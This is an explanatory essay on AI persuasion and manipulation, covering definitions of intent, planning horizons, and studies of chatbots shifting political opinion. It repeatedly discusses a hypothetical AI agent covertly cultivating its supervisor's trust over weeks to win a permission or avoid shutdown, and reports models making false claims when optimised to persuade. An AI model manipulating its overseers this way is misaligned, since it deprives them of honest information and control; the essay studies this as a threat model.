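# How much planning AI manipulation needs, from mass persuasion to the targeting of overseers

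## Persuasion, manipulation and two ways of training a system to talk

AI systems that converse in ordinary language can change what people believe, feel and do, sometimes with almost no foresight and sometimes with a great deal. Suppose that a person asks a chatbot whether to give to famine relief, and it answers with a stirring paragraph about how little it costs to keep a child alive. Charities, preachers and newspaper columnists have written thousands of paragraphs like it, and the chatbot can produce another without estimating how this reader will react. Now suppose that an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions, needs its supervisor's permission to use some resource. It sends messages that build the supervisor's trust for weeks before it asks. No earlier text contains the right words for this supervisor at this time, so the agent has to predict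 how the supervisor will react and choose each message with a request in mind that may be weeks away.

The supervisor case is hypothetical, and it differs from the famine appeal in both foresight and audience. A listener is anyone whose beliefs, feelings or actions a system's words may change. The supervisor is also an overseer, which is a listener with authority over the system, such as the power to correct it, shut it down or grant it resources.

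### Four words for influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in AI research, is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Jones and Bergen (2024) use the word this way in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of work on persuasive language models. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which is covert and exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. The division owes much to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) described online manipulation as covert influence aimed at such weaknesses. They considered the loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any loss of money. People can explain how and why rational persuasion changed their minds, but after being manipulated they cannot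 make sense of their own motives when they look back.

Some authors use "persuasion" only for honest influence, so the claim that a model is "more persuasive" than people may not cover manipulation. A model instructed to change minds will probably use both honest persuasion and manipulation, and the selective use of true facts falls somewhere between the two.

Deception is manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs, but not all manipulation needs them. In an example from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a person who wants to keep someone off a flight can talk about recent crashes that really happened. Jones and Bergen also distinguish strategic deception, where a system can give true answers but gives misleading ones when rewards or instructions favour them. A chatbot that invents a book title misleads its reader without being selective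 in this way.

Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact. Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, describe it as reducing a person's acceptable options to one, which the person then rationally takes. An agent that threatened to publish the supervisor's private letters would be using coercion. The agent that spends weeks gaining the supervisor's trust leaves every option open and tries to change how the supervisor sees them.

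### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Definitions of manipulation written for people assume that the manipulator has beliefs and intentions, and whether machines have either is disputed. Carroll and colleagues, who write about manipulation that no designer intended, break the idea into four questions about a system: whether it has an incentive to influence people, whether it has intent, whether its influence is hidden, and whether that influence is harmful.

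A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender system, the software that picks the next video, may be rewarded for viewing time. It can then increase its reward by leading viewers into a very long series, which they finish mainly because they have already watched so many hours of it. A system may not act on such an incentive if it has had too little data or training to learn how. Researchers can map incentives with causal diagrams that trace the routes from a system's actions to its reward. But manipulative behaviour can also appear where nothing rewards influence, because a model has copied it from human writing. Carroll and colleagues therefore insist on examining the training data as well as the objective.

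Intent is the question closest to planning. On their account, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They use this definition only to distinguish a manipulative act that happens by chance from one that belongs to a systematic pattern serving some later outcome. They make no claim about machine minds or moral status, and they leave responsibility with the designers. Several authors have proposed tests for telling chance manipulation from systematic manipulation, but none is generally accepted.

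Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues suspect that manipulation always requires some of it. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. It is less clear exactly what people must be unaware of. A user might know that a recommender is in use but not what its designers trained it to maximise. Asking users is also unreliable, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

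Harm may be the hardest of the four to define, though it looks the simplest. Changing the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone, and many would call that a benefit even though it bypasses deliberation. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, which requires estimating how the person would have developed otherwise. Measuring harm as change from a person's earlier self would not work, because a news service would then harm every reader it informs. Forbidding systems to change people would not work either, because software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is useless unless it changes the pupil's beliefs.

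The famine appeal needs no incentive or intent, its purpose is obvious, and it probably does no harm. The agent trying to win over its supervisor has intent in the sense just given and hides its purpose. The harm it does depends largely on how it uses the permission.

### Why no definition is settled

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, even among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with some cases. If bypassing reason requires hidden influence, the first account excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are usually obvious. If any non-rational influence counts, it includes dressing up for a job interview. The trickery account covers Iago, who fills Othello with false suspicions,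 but not teenagers who press a friend to smoke, while the pressure account has the opposite problem. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers both cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Shlomo Cohen, among others, has concluded that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions and that cases shade into one another.

Machines make this worse, because many accounts of manipulation require intent. The encyclopedia's example is an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever ones hold users longest. It could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them on purpose. One response is to drop the requirement of intent. Another is to keep it and deny that such an algorithm manipulates anyone. Intermediate views hold that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that it is enough that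 the system or its designer took no care over how the influence worked. Carroll and colleagues see a problem either way. If the definition includes intent, one must measure something that has no agreed measure, but if it doesn't, a system that hits on a harmful trick once while exploring at random counts as a manipulator.

Law and testing practice also differ on what counts as harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Their own study, done at Google, treats the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, whatever the outcome. Across nine experiments, 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India either discussed public policy, finance or health with a model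 or read static information cards. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Regulators could therefore rank the same systems differently depending on whether they measured tactics or effects. On AI agents, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

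We can study how much planning an act of influence requires without settling the definition. That question concerns how a system came to choose its words, so the answer starts with how the system learned to produce them.

### Imitation, then reward

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, many billions of them in large models. During pre-training, developers run the model over an immense collection of text, mostly human writing, and have it predict each next word. When the model gives a low probability to the word the writer used, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely in that context. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,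 2026) states that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing.

This is training by imitation. The system learns to write what a person would have written, and the procedure doesn't measure how the text affects a reader. Developers often train the system further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which is still imitation if people wrote them. A system can learn manipulative language from imitation alone. Novels often contain characters who manipulate each other, and Carroll and colleagues note that such passages are hard to filter out because manipulation can be subtle.

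The usual next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from an automatic check for mathematics or computer code, but for conversation it often comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, and developers build a reward function that predicts those judgements, then train the model to score well on it.

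At that point the training signal includes a listener's reaction, so training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. If the people judging answers tend to approve of a confident tone even when the content is wrong, training will favour that tone. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible reason language models often sound authoritative while giving false information.

Jones and Bergen identify instructions as another source of persuasive behaviour. A model learns in training that a request to talk someone into donating is usually followed by an attempt to do so, and it responds to such a request by making the attempt. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a goal through instructions that the participants could not see. A model can therefore have an aim in a conversation that did not come from either stage of training.

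The two kinds of training also mix. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If reward shaped the teacher, the student learns to imitate behavior that reward produced, even though it received no reward itself. A model's training is purely imitative only if the text it copies came from people.

### What planning means for a machine

Planning is choosing an action by comparing its predicted consequences with those of the alternatives. A chess program does this when it lists its possible moves, predicts the positions each would lead to after the opponent's likely replies, scores those positions and plays the move with the best score. When the action is a message, its consequences depend on how a person reacts, so the system needs a listener model, meaning whatever in it predicts how a listener will react to different messages.

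This is not a claim about consciousness, and the comparing need not happen in words, though sometimes it does. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues describe agents with added software that lets them plan ahead and pursue goals. But a system's predictions may also be implicit in its weights, where nobody can simply read them. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may represent the world in categories unlike ours, so a process that results in influencing someone's mind may not look like a plan to do so, even to a researcher who can inspect it.

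A system rewarded over many conversations can learn a habit that works on listeners, then use it without comparing possible messages, because trial and error in training has already selected it. Foresight can therefore be in the system's own choice of message or in the reward that trained it. Each has its own horizon, which is how far ahead, in steps or time, consequences count. An outsider usually cannot tell from a single message which is at work, or whether either is, because a system that plans and one that only copies could write the same famine appeal.

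### Threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and what that route requires. Jones and Bergen use the common division between misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system's behaviour leads to harm even though the user intends none. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* makes finer distinctions, separating people who use their agents against other people, agents that steer their own users, and outside attackers who manipulate the agent. It also lists advertisers, platform operators and others who shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives, without hostile intent. It argues that each of these problems needs different safeguards.

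Planning should be classed as something a route to harm requires, whoever or whatever does it. A propagandist can decide whom to reach, when and with what theme, and needs only fluent text from the model. The campaign involves planning even if the model does none. If no person is steering towards the harm, any planning it requires has to come from the system or from the reward that trained it.

How much planning a harm requires determines which systems could cause it. Any competent model trained on human text can cause a harm that requires only reproducing persuasive writing, including a small model that anyone can download and run. A slow campaign to win over one supervisor requires much more. The system needs a sufficiently accurate model of that person, something in its training or instructions that makes the eventual permission matter to its choices, and probably a way to carry information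 between conversations.

How much planning a manipulation needs also determines which safeguards are worth trying. Wiping a system's memory between conversations might do a lot to prevent the campaign against the supervisor, but it does nothing about a paragraph that manipulates people the first time they read it. Removing manipulative passages from the training text limits what a model can copy, but does much less to limit what a capable system could work out by predicting reactions. A harm that needs little planning can still be large, since a copied paragraph can reach millions of people, while weeks of careful work on a single overseer may fail.

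## How far ahead an act of influence has to look

Most of the manipulation that worries people needs more foresight than the famine appeal and less than the slow campaign to win over a supervisor. Four levels are enough to classify it, and they differ in what a person or process must predict about the listener for the words to work.

### Four levels

At the lowest level there is no forecast of the listener, as when a system writes the famine appeal by imitation alone.

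A system using a next-reaction forecast chooses the message with the best predicted immediate response and ignores any later effects. Websites do a crude version of this when they show two headlines to different visitors for an hour and keep the one that gets more clicks.

A system that plans within one conversation chooses earlier messages to make later ones work. Often the first step is to find out what the listener believes. A nurse whose patient refuses a vaccine might ask what worries them, because reassurance about needles won't help someone who fears side effects. The question doesn't persuade the patient by itself, so a system that aims only to persuade by the next reply has no reason to ask it.

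At the highest level, the plan spans several conversations or people, and its goal goes beyond changing anyone's opinion to obtaining something such as a permission, a vote or a decision not to shut a system down. The campaign to win over the supervisor belongs here because the supervisor's trust is only a means to getting the permission.

| Level | What the planner must know about the listener | Feedback needed to learn it | What counts as success |
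|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Nothing beyond what the request reveals | None from listeners, only examples of text | The text resembles what a person would have written |
| Next-reaction forecast | How people like this one respond to a single message | Immediate responses, such as clicks or ratings | The best next response |
| Plan within one conversation | What this person believes and wants, and how each message will change that | How whole conversations ended | What the listener thinks or does at the end |
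| Plan across conversations or people | Also what the person will remember, whom they consult and what they have the power to do | Outcomes that arrive weeks later, or predictions good enough to replace them | A change in the world that the listener can bring about |

Feedback is probably the main reason the higher levels are harder to learn. An AI can learn from millions of clicks that each arrive within seconds, but a supervisor's decision comes only once, after weeks of messages, and the AI can't tell from it which messages mattered.

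A longer horizon also allows forms of influence that take many steps. A recommender cannot get a viewer addicted in a single step, as Carroll and colleagues point out, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could try. However, even a recommender that optimises only for the next click makes thousands of choices a year for the same viewer, and these may add up to a slow change that nobody planned.

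### A fundraiser who can ask at once or help first

Suppose that a charity runs a chatbot for visitors to its website, and that the chatbot has two options. It can ask for a donation at once, which succeeds with probability 0.20, and a refusal ends the conversation. Or it can first help the visitor with something, such as a confusing tax form, and then ask. Helping wins the visitor's trust with probability 0.7. A visitor who trusts the chatbot gives with probability 0.6, and one who doesn't gives with probability 0.2. Helping first therefore succeeds with probability

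0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

A next-reaction forecaster that values only donations compares the chances of getting one in the next reply. The chance is 0.20 if it asks and zero if it helps, since nobody donates in reply to advice about a tax form. So it asks at once and gets donations from 20 visitors in a hundred. Its forecasts are perfectly accurate, but they stop one step before the trust built by helping would raise the chance of a donation. A planner that looks to the end of the conversation helps first and gets donations from 48 in a hundred.

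An imitator doesn't forecast the visitor's response at all. Suppose that it learned from transcripts of human fundraisers, 30% of whom help first, and that it copies the two approaches in the same proportions. Its success rate is

0.3 × 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.284.

The imitator does better than the forecaster even though it looks less far ahead itself. Some of the people it copies looked ahead, or learned from colleagues who had, and the transcripts record what they did. In this example, copying people beats looking one step ahead if even a few of them help first, because each extra percentage point of helpers adds 0.0028 to the success rate. The imitator matches the planner only if everyone it copies helps first.

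These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that help from a chatbot wins as much trust as help from a person. They also don't account for visitors who leave as soon as the form is done. Helping first would still be better unless more than about 58% of visitors left at that point.

A system's goal matters as much as how far ahead it looks. If the designers scored the forecaster on how warmly visitors respond, it would help every time and might never ask for money. If they scored the first message on warmth and the second on donations, it would do what the planner does. But then the designers would have done the planning, by noticing that trust leads to donations and building that into the score.

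### Four places where the planning can sit

A log can show that the chatbot helped before asking for a donation, but not who or what worked out that order. The running system may have compared the two options for this visitor. Training may have produced the order, if developers rewarded donations over many complete conversations and the habit of helping first survived because it raised more money. The operator, who sets the system up for a particular use, may have written the order into its instructions. Or human fundraisers may have worked it out years ago, and the system imitates them.

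These systems differ in how they adapt when circumstances change. Suppose a scandal makes visitors so suspicious of free help that asking for a donation immediately becomes the better choice. A system that plans can switch as soon as it learns of the scandal. A trained habit lasts until developers retrain the system on new outcomes, and written instructions last until the operator rewrites them. An imitator continues as before until human fundraisers change their approach and developers collect new transcripts.

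Responsibility may also depend on whether the owner or the algorithm did the planning. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law, mainly English and American, to define intent in ways that could apply to software. An owner who means an algorithm to commit a crime is guilty in the same way as anyone else who uses a tool to commit one. But if the algorithm learned the behaviour without the owner intending it, it could cause harm for which nobody is criminally responsible.

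One plan can be split among several of these places. An operator might set the goal, training might instill a habit of building trust, and the running system might choose when to ask.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually on the right is an agent if it would go left once it learned that the cheese had moved. Moving the cheese tests this only if the mouse can learn of the change.

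One proposed test for goal-directed influence is whether a system would change its messages if people began to react to them differently. If it would, its effect on people is part of the reason for those messages. Carroll and colleagues suggest using the same procedure to look for intent, by checking whether a system adapts in ways that maintain or increase its influence over a person.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. They count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced different behaviour in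 a different environment, but generally not the finished policy, because its rule is frozen. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The test can also expose influence that a quick analysis misses. To stop recommenders from changing their users, other researchers had proposed rewarding the recommenders for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually build such models from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the records would change, then the predictions, then the recommender's policy. By this test, the recommender would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

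### Definitions of intent

A system may respond to many effects of its actions, so we also need to know which ones it is trying to produce. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) assume an agent that maximises its expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Under their definition, the agent intends an action if it had an alternative and no alternative had higher expected utility.

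Identifying an agent's intended effects requires a thought experiment. Some outcome is fixed at the value the agent's chosen action would have given it, and the agent chooses again from a reference set of other actions. If one of them is now at least as good as the original, the agent chose the original in order to affect that outcome. When an agent has several reasons, several outcomes may need to be fixed together, but the set must contain no more outcomes than necessary, so that side effects are not counted as intended.

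In the fundraising example, helping first is worth 0.48 to the planner and asking at once is worth 0.20. If the donation were fixed at the value that helping would have produced, asking at once would also be worth 0.48, so the planner helps in order to get the donation. The same would be true if only the visitor's trust were fixed in this way, so the planner also intends to win trust, as a means. But if the tax form were certain to get done anyway, and trust came only from receiving help, asking at once would still be worth 0.20 and the planner would still help first. It therefore doesn't help in order to get the form done, though the visitor might well think it does.

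Whether an effect counts as intended depends on the reference set, which is the set of alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both effects if the alternative was no job, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay. Their definitions also depend on which variables the investigator puts in the model, so two careful people can disagree about what the same agent intended.

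The third part of their account, which identifies the specific result an agent wants, has a more serious problem because it counts a result as intended only if the agent considers it the best possible one. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a recommender that is rewarded for viewing time, so its best possible outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends people to watch when they fall asleep, which it cannot influence, but not when it hooks them with addictive videos. Ward and colleagues instead say that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. They apply this test to outcomes in particular circumstances, so the case of the sleeping viewer doesn't affect whether the recommender intends other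 people to watch.

Their approach also yields a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing what the system values. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but not when the question mentioned an apple. In another version, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and told the model to write out its reasoning. The model wrote that it needed "monkey" first, got the user to say it, and then moved on to "banana". This is a small plan within one conversation, but the operator's instructions supplied both the goal and the order of the steps.

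The same test gave a misleading result on a translation task. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it read the added sentence, or the sentence may have shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed always gives it other information too.

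Ashton's definition of direct intent requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw by its own estimate that the action could cause the result, and aimed at the result. The aim can be implicit, in which case the agent only needs to have had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. A low chance of success does not rule out intent, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Ashton also counts necessary steps towards an intended result as intended, citing an English case in which a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt an official. By that rule, an agent that builds a supervisor's trust because it needs the trust to get a permission intends both the trust and the permission.

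Unlike the other definitions, the law can count a foreseen side effect as intended. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money may not want to kill the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds it to definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, under which the deaths would be unintended. This matters for manipulation because a system that sought only longer conversations might foresee that some users would become dependent on it.

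### A memorised script and a trained habit

A chatbot that recites a memorised sales script, with compliments at the start and the price at the end, fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it would carry on even if compliments began to put customers off. The chatbot and the scriptwriter together would probably pass. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives no clear answer, because it starts from a utility function and nothing shows that the chatbot has one. An investigator will find that the chatbot intends sales if they assume it values them, but that it intends nothing if they assume it can only recite. Under Ashton's definition, the result depends on whether the chatbot foresees the effect of its words, and a chatbot that only recites doesn't.

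A habit learned from reward is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues would usually deny that the policy is an agent once training has stopped. Model-free reinforcement learning methods learn which actions earn reward without building a model of what the actions do. Ashton says that these methods still plan implicitly, because the rewards they learn to expect carry information about later states. Ashton also suggests that deploying an algorithm with a fixed policy arguably commits it to future acts. But direct intent requires the system to foresee the result by its own estimate as well, and a model-free system may contain no such estimate.

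Language models make planning even harder to distinguish from habit, because their behaviour can change with what they read while their weights stay fixed. If an operator tells the fundraising chatbot that a visitor resents favours, it may ask for a donation at once. That change could equally come from planning, from a second habit learned because suspicious visitors turned up in training, or from imitating what a tactful person would write after reading the same note. The test shows that the chatbot's behaviour depends on the effects of its words, but not which of the four sources produced that dependence. Testing with changes that neither the training nor any human writing covered would give better evidence, but such changes are hard to invent for a model that has read much of the internet. The tests can also miss real planning, for instance if a system recognises the experiment and behaves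 as usual.

Legislators have partly avoided the problem by looking at effects. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. It covered manipulative techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour, so a prosecutor who could show the effect would not have to prove the objective. But the draft also required the techniques to be "purposefully" manipulative, so intent still mattered. Franklin and colleagues also worried that a law about behaviour might miss a system that changed someone's preferences now and their behaviour only much later.

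### Does strong persuasion need a long horizon?

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, suggests that strong persuasion may need only short-horizon planning, while strategies for gaining power need long-horizon planning, which would take longer to develop. Society might then live with very persuasive AI for several years before it faced AI that could strategise. Barnes used "long-horizon planning" to mean general planning across different kinds of activity over months, of the sort that would let AI do 90% of a chief executive's job.

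Barnes's main reason was that persuasion is easy to train. Developers can pay people to talk to a system and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys about 30 million ten-minute conversations. Even if the reward depended on opinions several days later, she thought persuasion would be much easier to learn than acting in the world for days or years. A system can also imitate skilled human persuaders, and listeners' stated attitudes give a quick, approximate measure of success. She also guessed that persuading most people depends more on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of belonging to the right group than on careful argument.

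A system that plans only a short way ahead could still have lasting influence, even if no single act of persuasion has a lasting effect. It only has to persuade people to trust it above other sources and to come back before the effect wears off.

Barnes described three forms such persuasion might take and estimated the chance that each would be technically possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning, though she called her numbers "very made-up". She gave 15% to an AI that about half of people would trust above other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it might lie. She gave 30% to a companion with as much influence on someone's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and 30% to an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that people let it filter their news.

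Barnes had other doubts. Evolution probably favoured people who were hard to manipulate, so there may be few easy tricks left to find. Political campaigning seemed to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. What people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, and data on lasting changes is harder to collect. The gap before strategic AI arrives might also be too short to matter. She put the whole threat at perhaps a tenth the size of standard alignment failures, and wrote that her essay was probably too concerned with which would come first.

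Her "short" horizon runs from minutes to hours, so it includes plans within one conversation as well as forecasts of the next reaction. The fundraiser example suggests that the difference matters, since the forecaster that looked only one reply ahead did worst. The argument is strongest for influence over opinions, where many brief successes can add up. It is weaker for getting a particular permission from a particular overseer, because messages that please the overseer today may not lead to the permission.

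The predicted gap also depends on long-horizon skill arriving slowly, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* suggests that developers will probably teach systems to reason on tasks with quick feedback and then transfer the skill to tasks with slow feedback. If this works, a lack of long-range training data offers little protection. *The most important graph in AI right now* is an interview with Barnes, who now runs METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. When it appeared, models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert an hour, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such tasks are still far from handling a wary supervisor for weeks, but they do require keeping to a goal through many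 steps.

A system that can plan may not need extraordinary powers of persuasion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that, without safeguards, a powerful AI could convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. According to the essay, such an AI probably couldn't convince people of something as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to in order to achieve its goals.

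## Shifting opinion across a whole public

A campaigner trying to shift a country's opinion doesn't need to predict how any one person will react, because only the average matters. Suppose a message moves some readers by twelve points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, leaves others where they were and annoys a few. The campaigner gains as long as the average shift is positive, and can estimate that average by testing the message on a sample. A system can therefore write such messages by imitation alone, and to choose the best of several drafts it only needs to forecast readers' next reaction.

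Predicting how individuals will respond helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose that message A moves everyone by 8 points, while message B moves half the public by 10 points and the other half by 4. A campaigner who can't tell the two halves apart does best by sending everyone A, which gains 8 points. One who can tell them apart sends each person the better message and gains 9 points on average, so perfect knowledge of every listener adds one point. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about how much people's responses to the same message differ, although most think that targeting messages at individuals or groups works.

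### Written messages and chats with voters

The simplest form of mass persuasion gives every reader the same text. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people. Messages from openly available language models changed readers' attitudes even on divisive policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither tailored messages nor an interactive exchange meant to make people think harder about the issue was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

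*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots around real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of them, and then answered again. They knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). The Canadian experiment had about 1,500 participants and the Polish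 one about 2,100.

For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because a two-point move on a rating scale does not mean that two voters in a hundred changed sides. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

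Lin and colleagues also had the model adapt its arguments to each participant's stated preferences, so the main results don't show how much a fixed script would have achieved. But among the 27 rhetorical strategies they compared, supplying factual information was one of the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. Some of the model's factual claims were wrong, more often when it argued for right-leaning candidates. Arguments that use only accurate claims can also mislead by omission, as one of the researchers says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

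### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated which features of an AI system make it more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

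OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This conflicts with Argyle and colleagues' finding about interaction, but the much larger sample is a reason to give it more weight. Even so, the fixed messages had 66% to 71% of the persuasive effect of conversations.

The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's experiences and listens before making a case, did worse than the simple instruction. So did moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values. Both depend on understanding the listener, but they may have done worse only because the models carried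 them out badly. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. For the second method, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's opinion, then had it choose the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and made a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively for conversation.

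Choosing a reply by its predicted effect is planning in a minimal sense. Because participants gave their new opinion only at the end, the reward model could in principle have selected a reply that made a later one more persuasive. Its demonstrated effect, however, was to increase the number of factual claims.

Developers' ordinary training choices also affected persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how much they shifted opinion, while using ten times as much computing power in pre-training would add an estimated 1.6 points.

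Personalisation added very little. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained them on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and built a reward model that used the same information. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one. Either people respond best to similar arguments, or the models couldn't predict the differences well enough to exploit them. The models had only a short profile of each person and no record of earlier conversations.

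The more persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions called for facts and evidence. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Combining the most persuasive settings would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

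### Volume in place of prediction

Skilled human persuaders can adapt to each listener, so a contest with them is a good test of whether adaptation matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI models beat random online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

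The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their past conversations. This helped by about one point, which could be chance. Limiting the AI to human length and speed closed the gap. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

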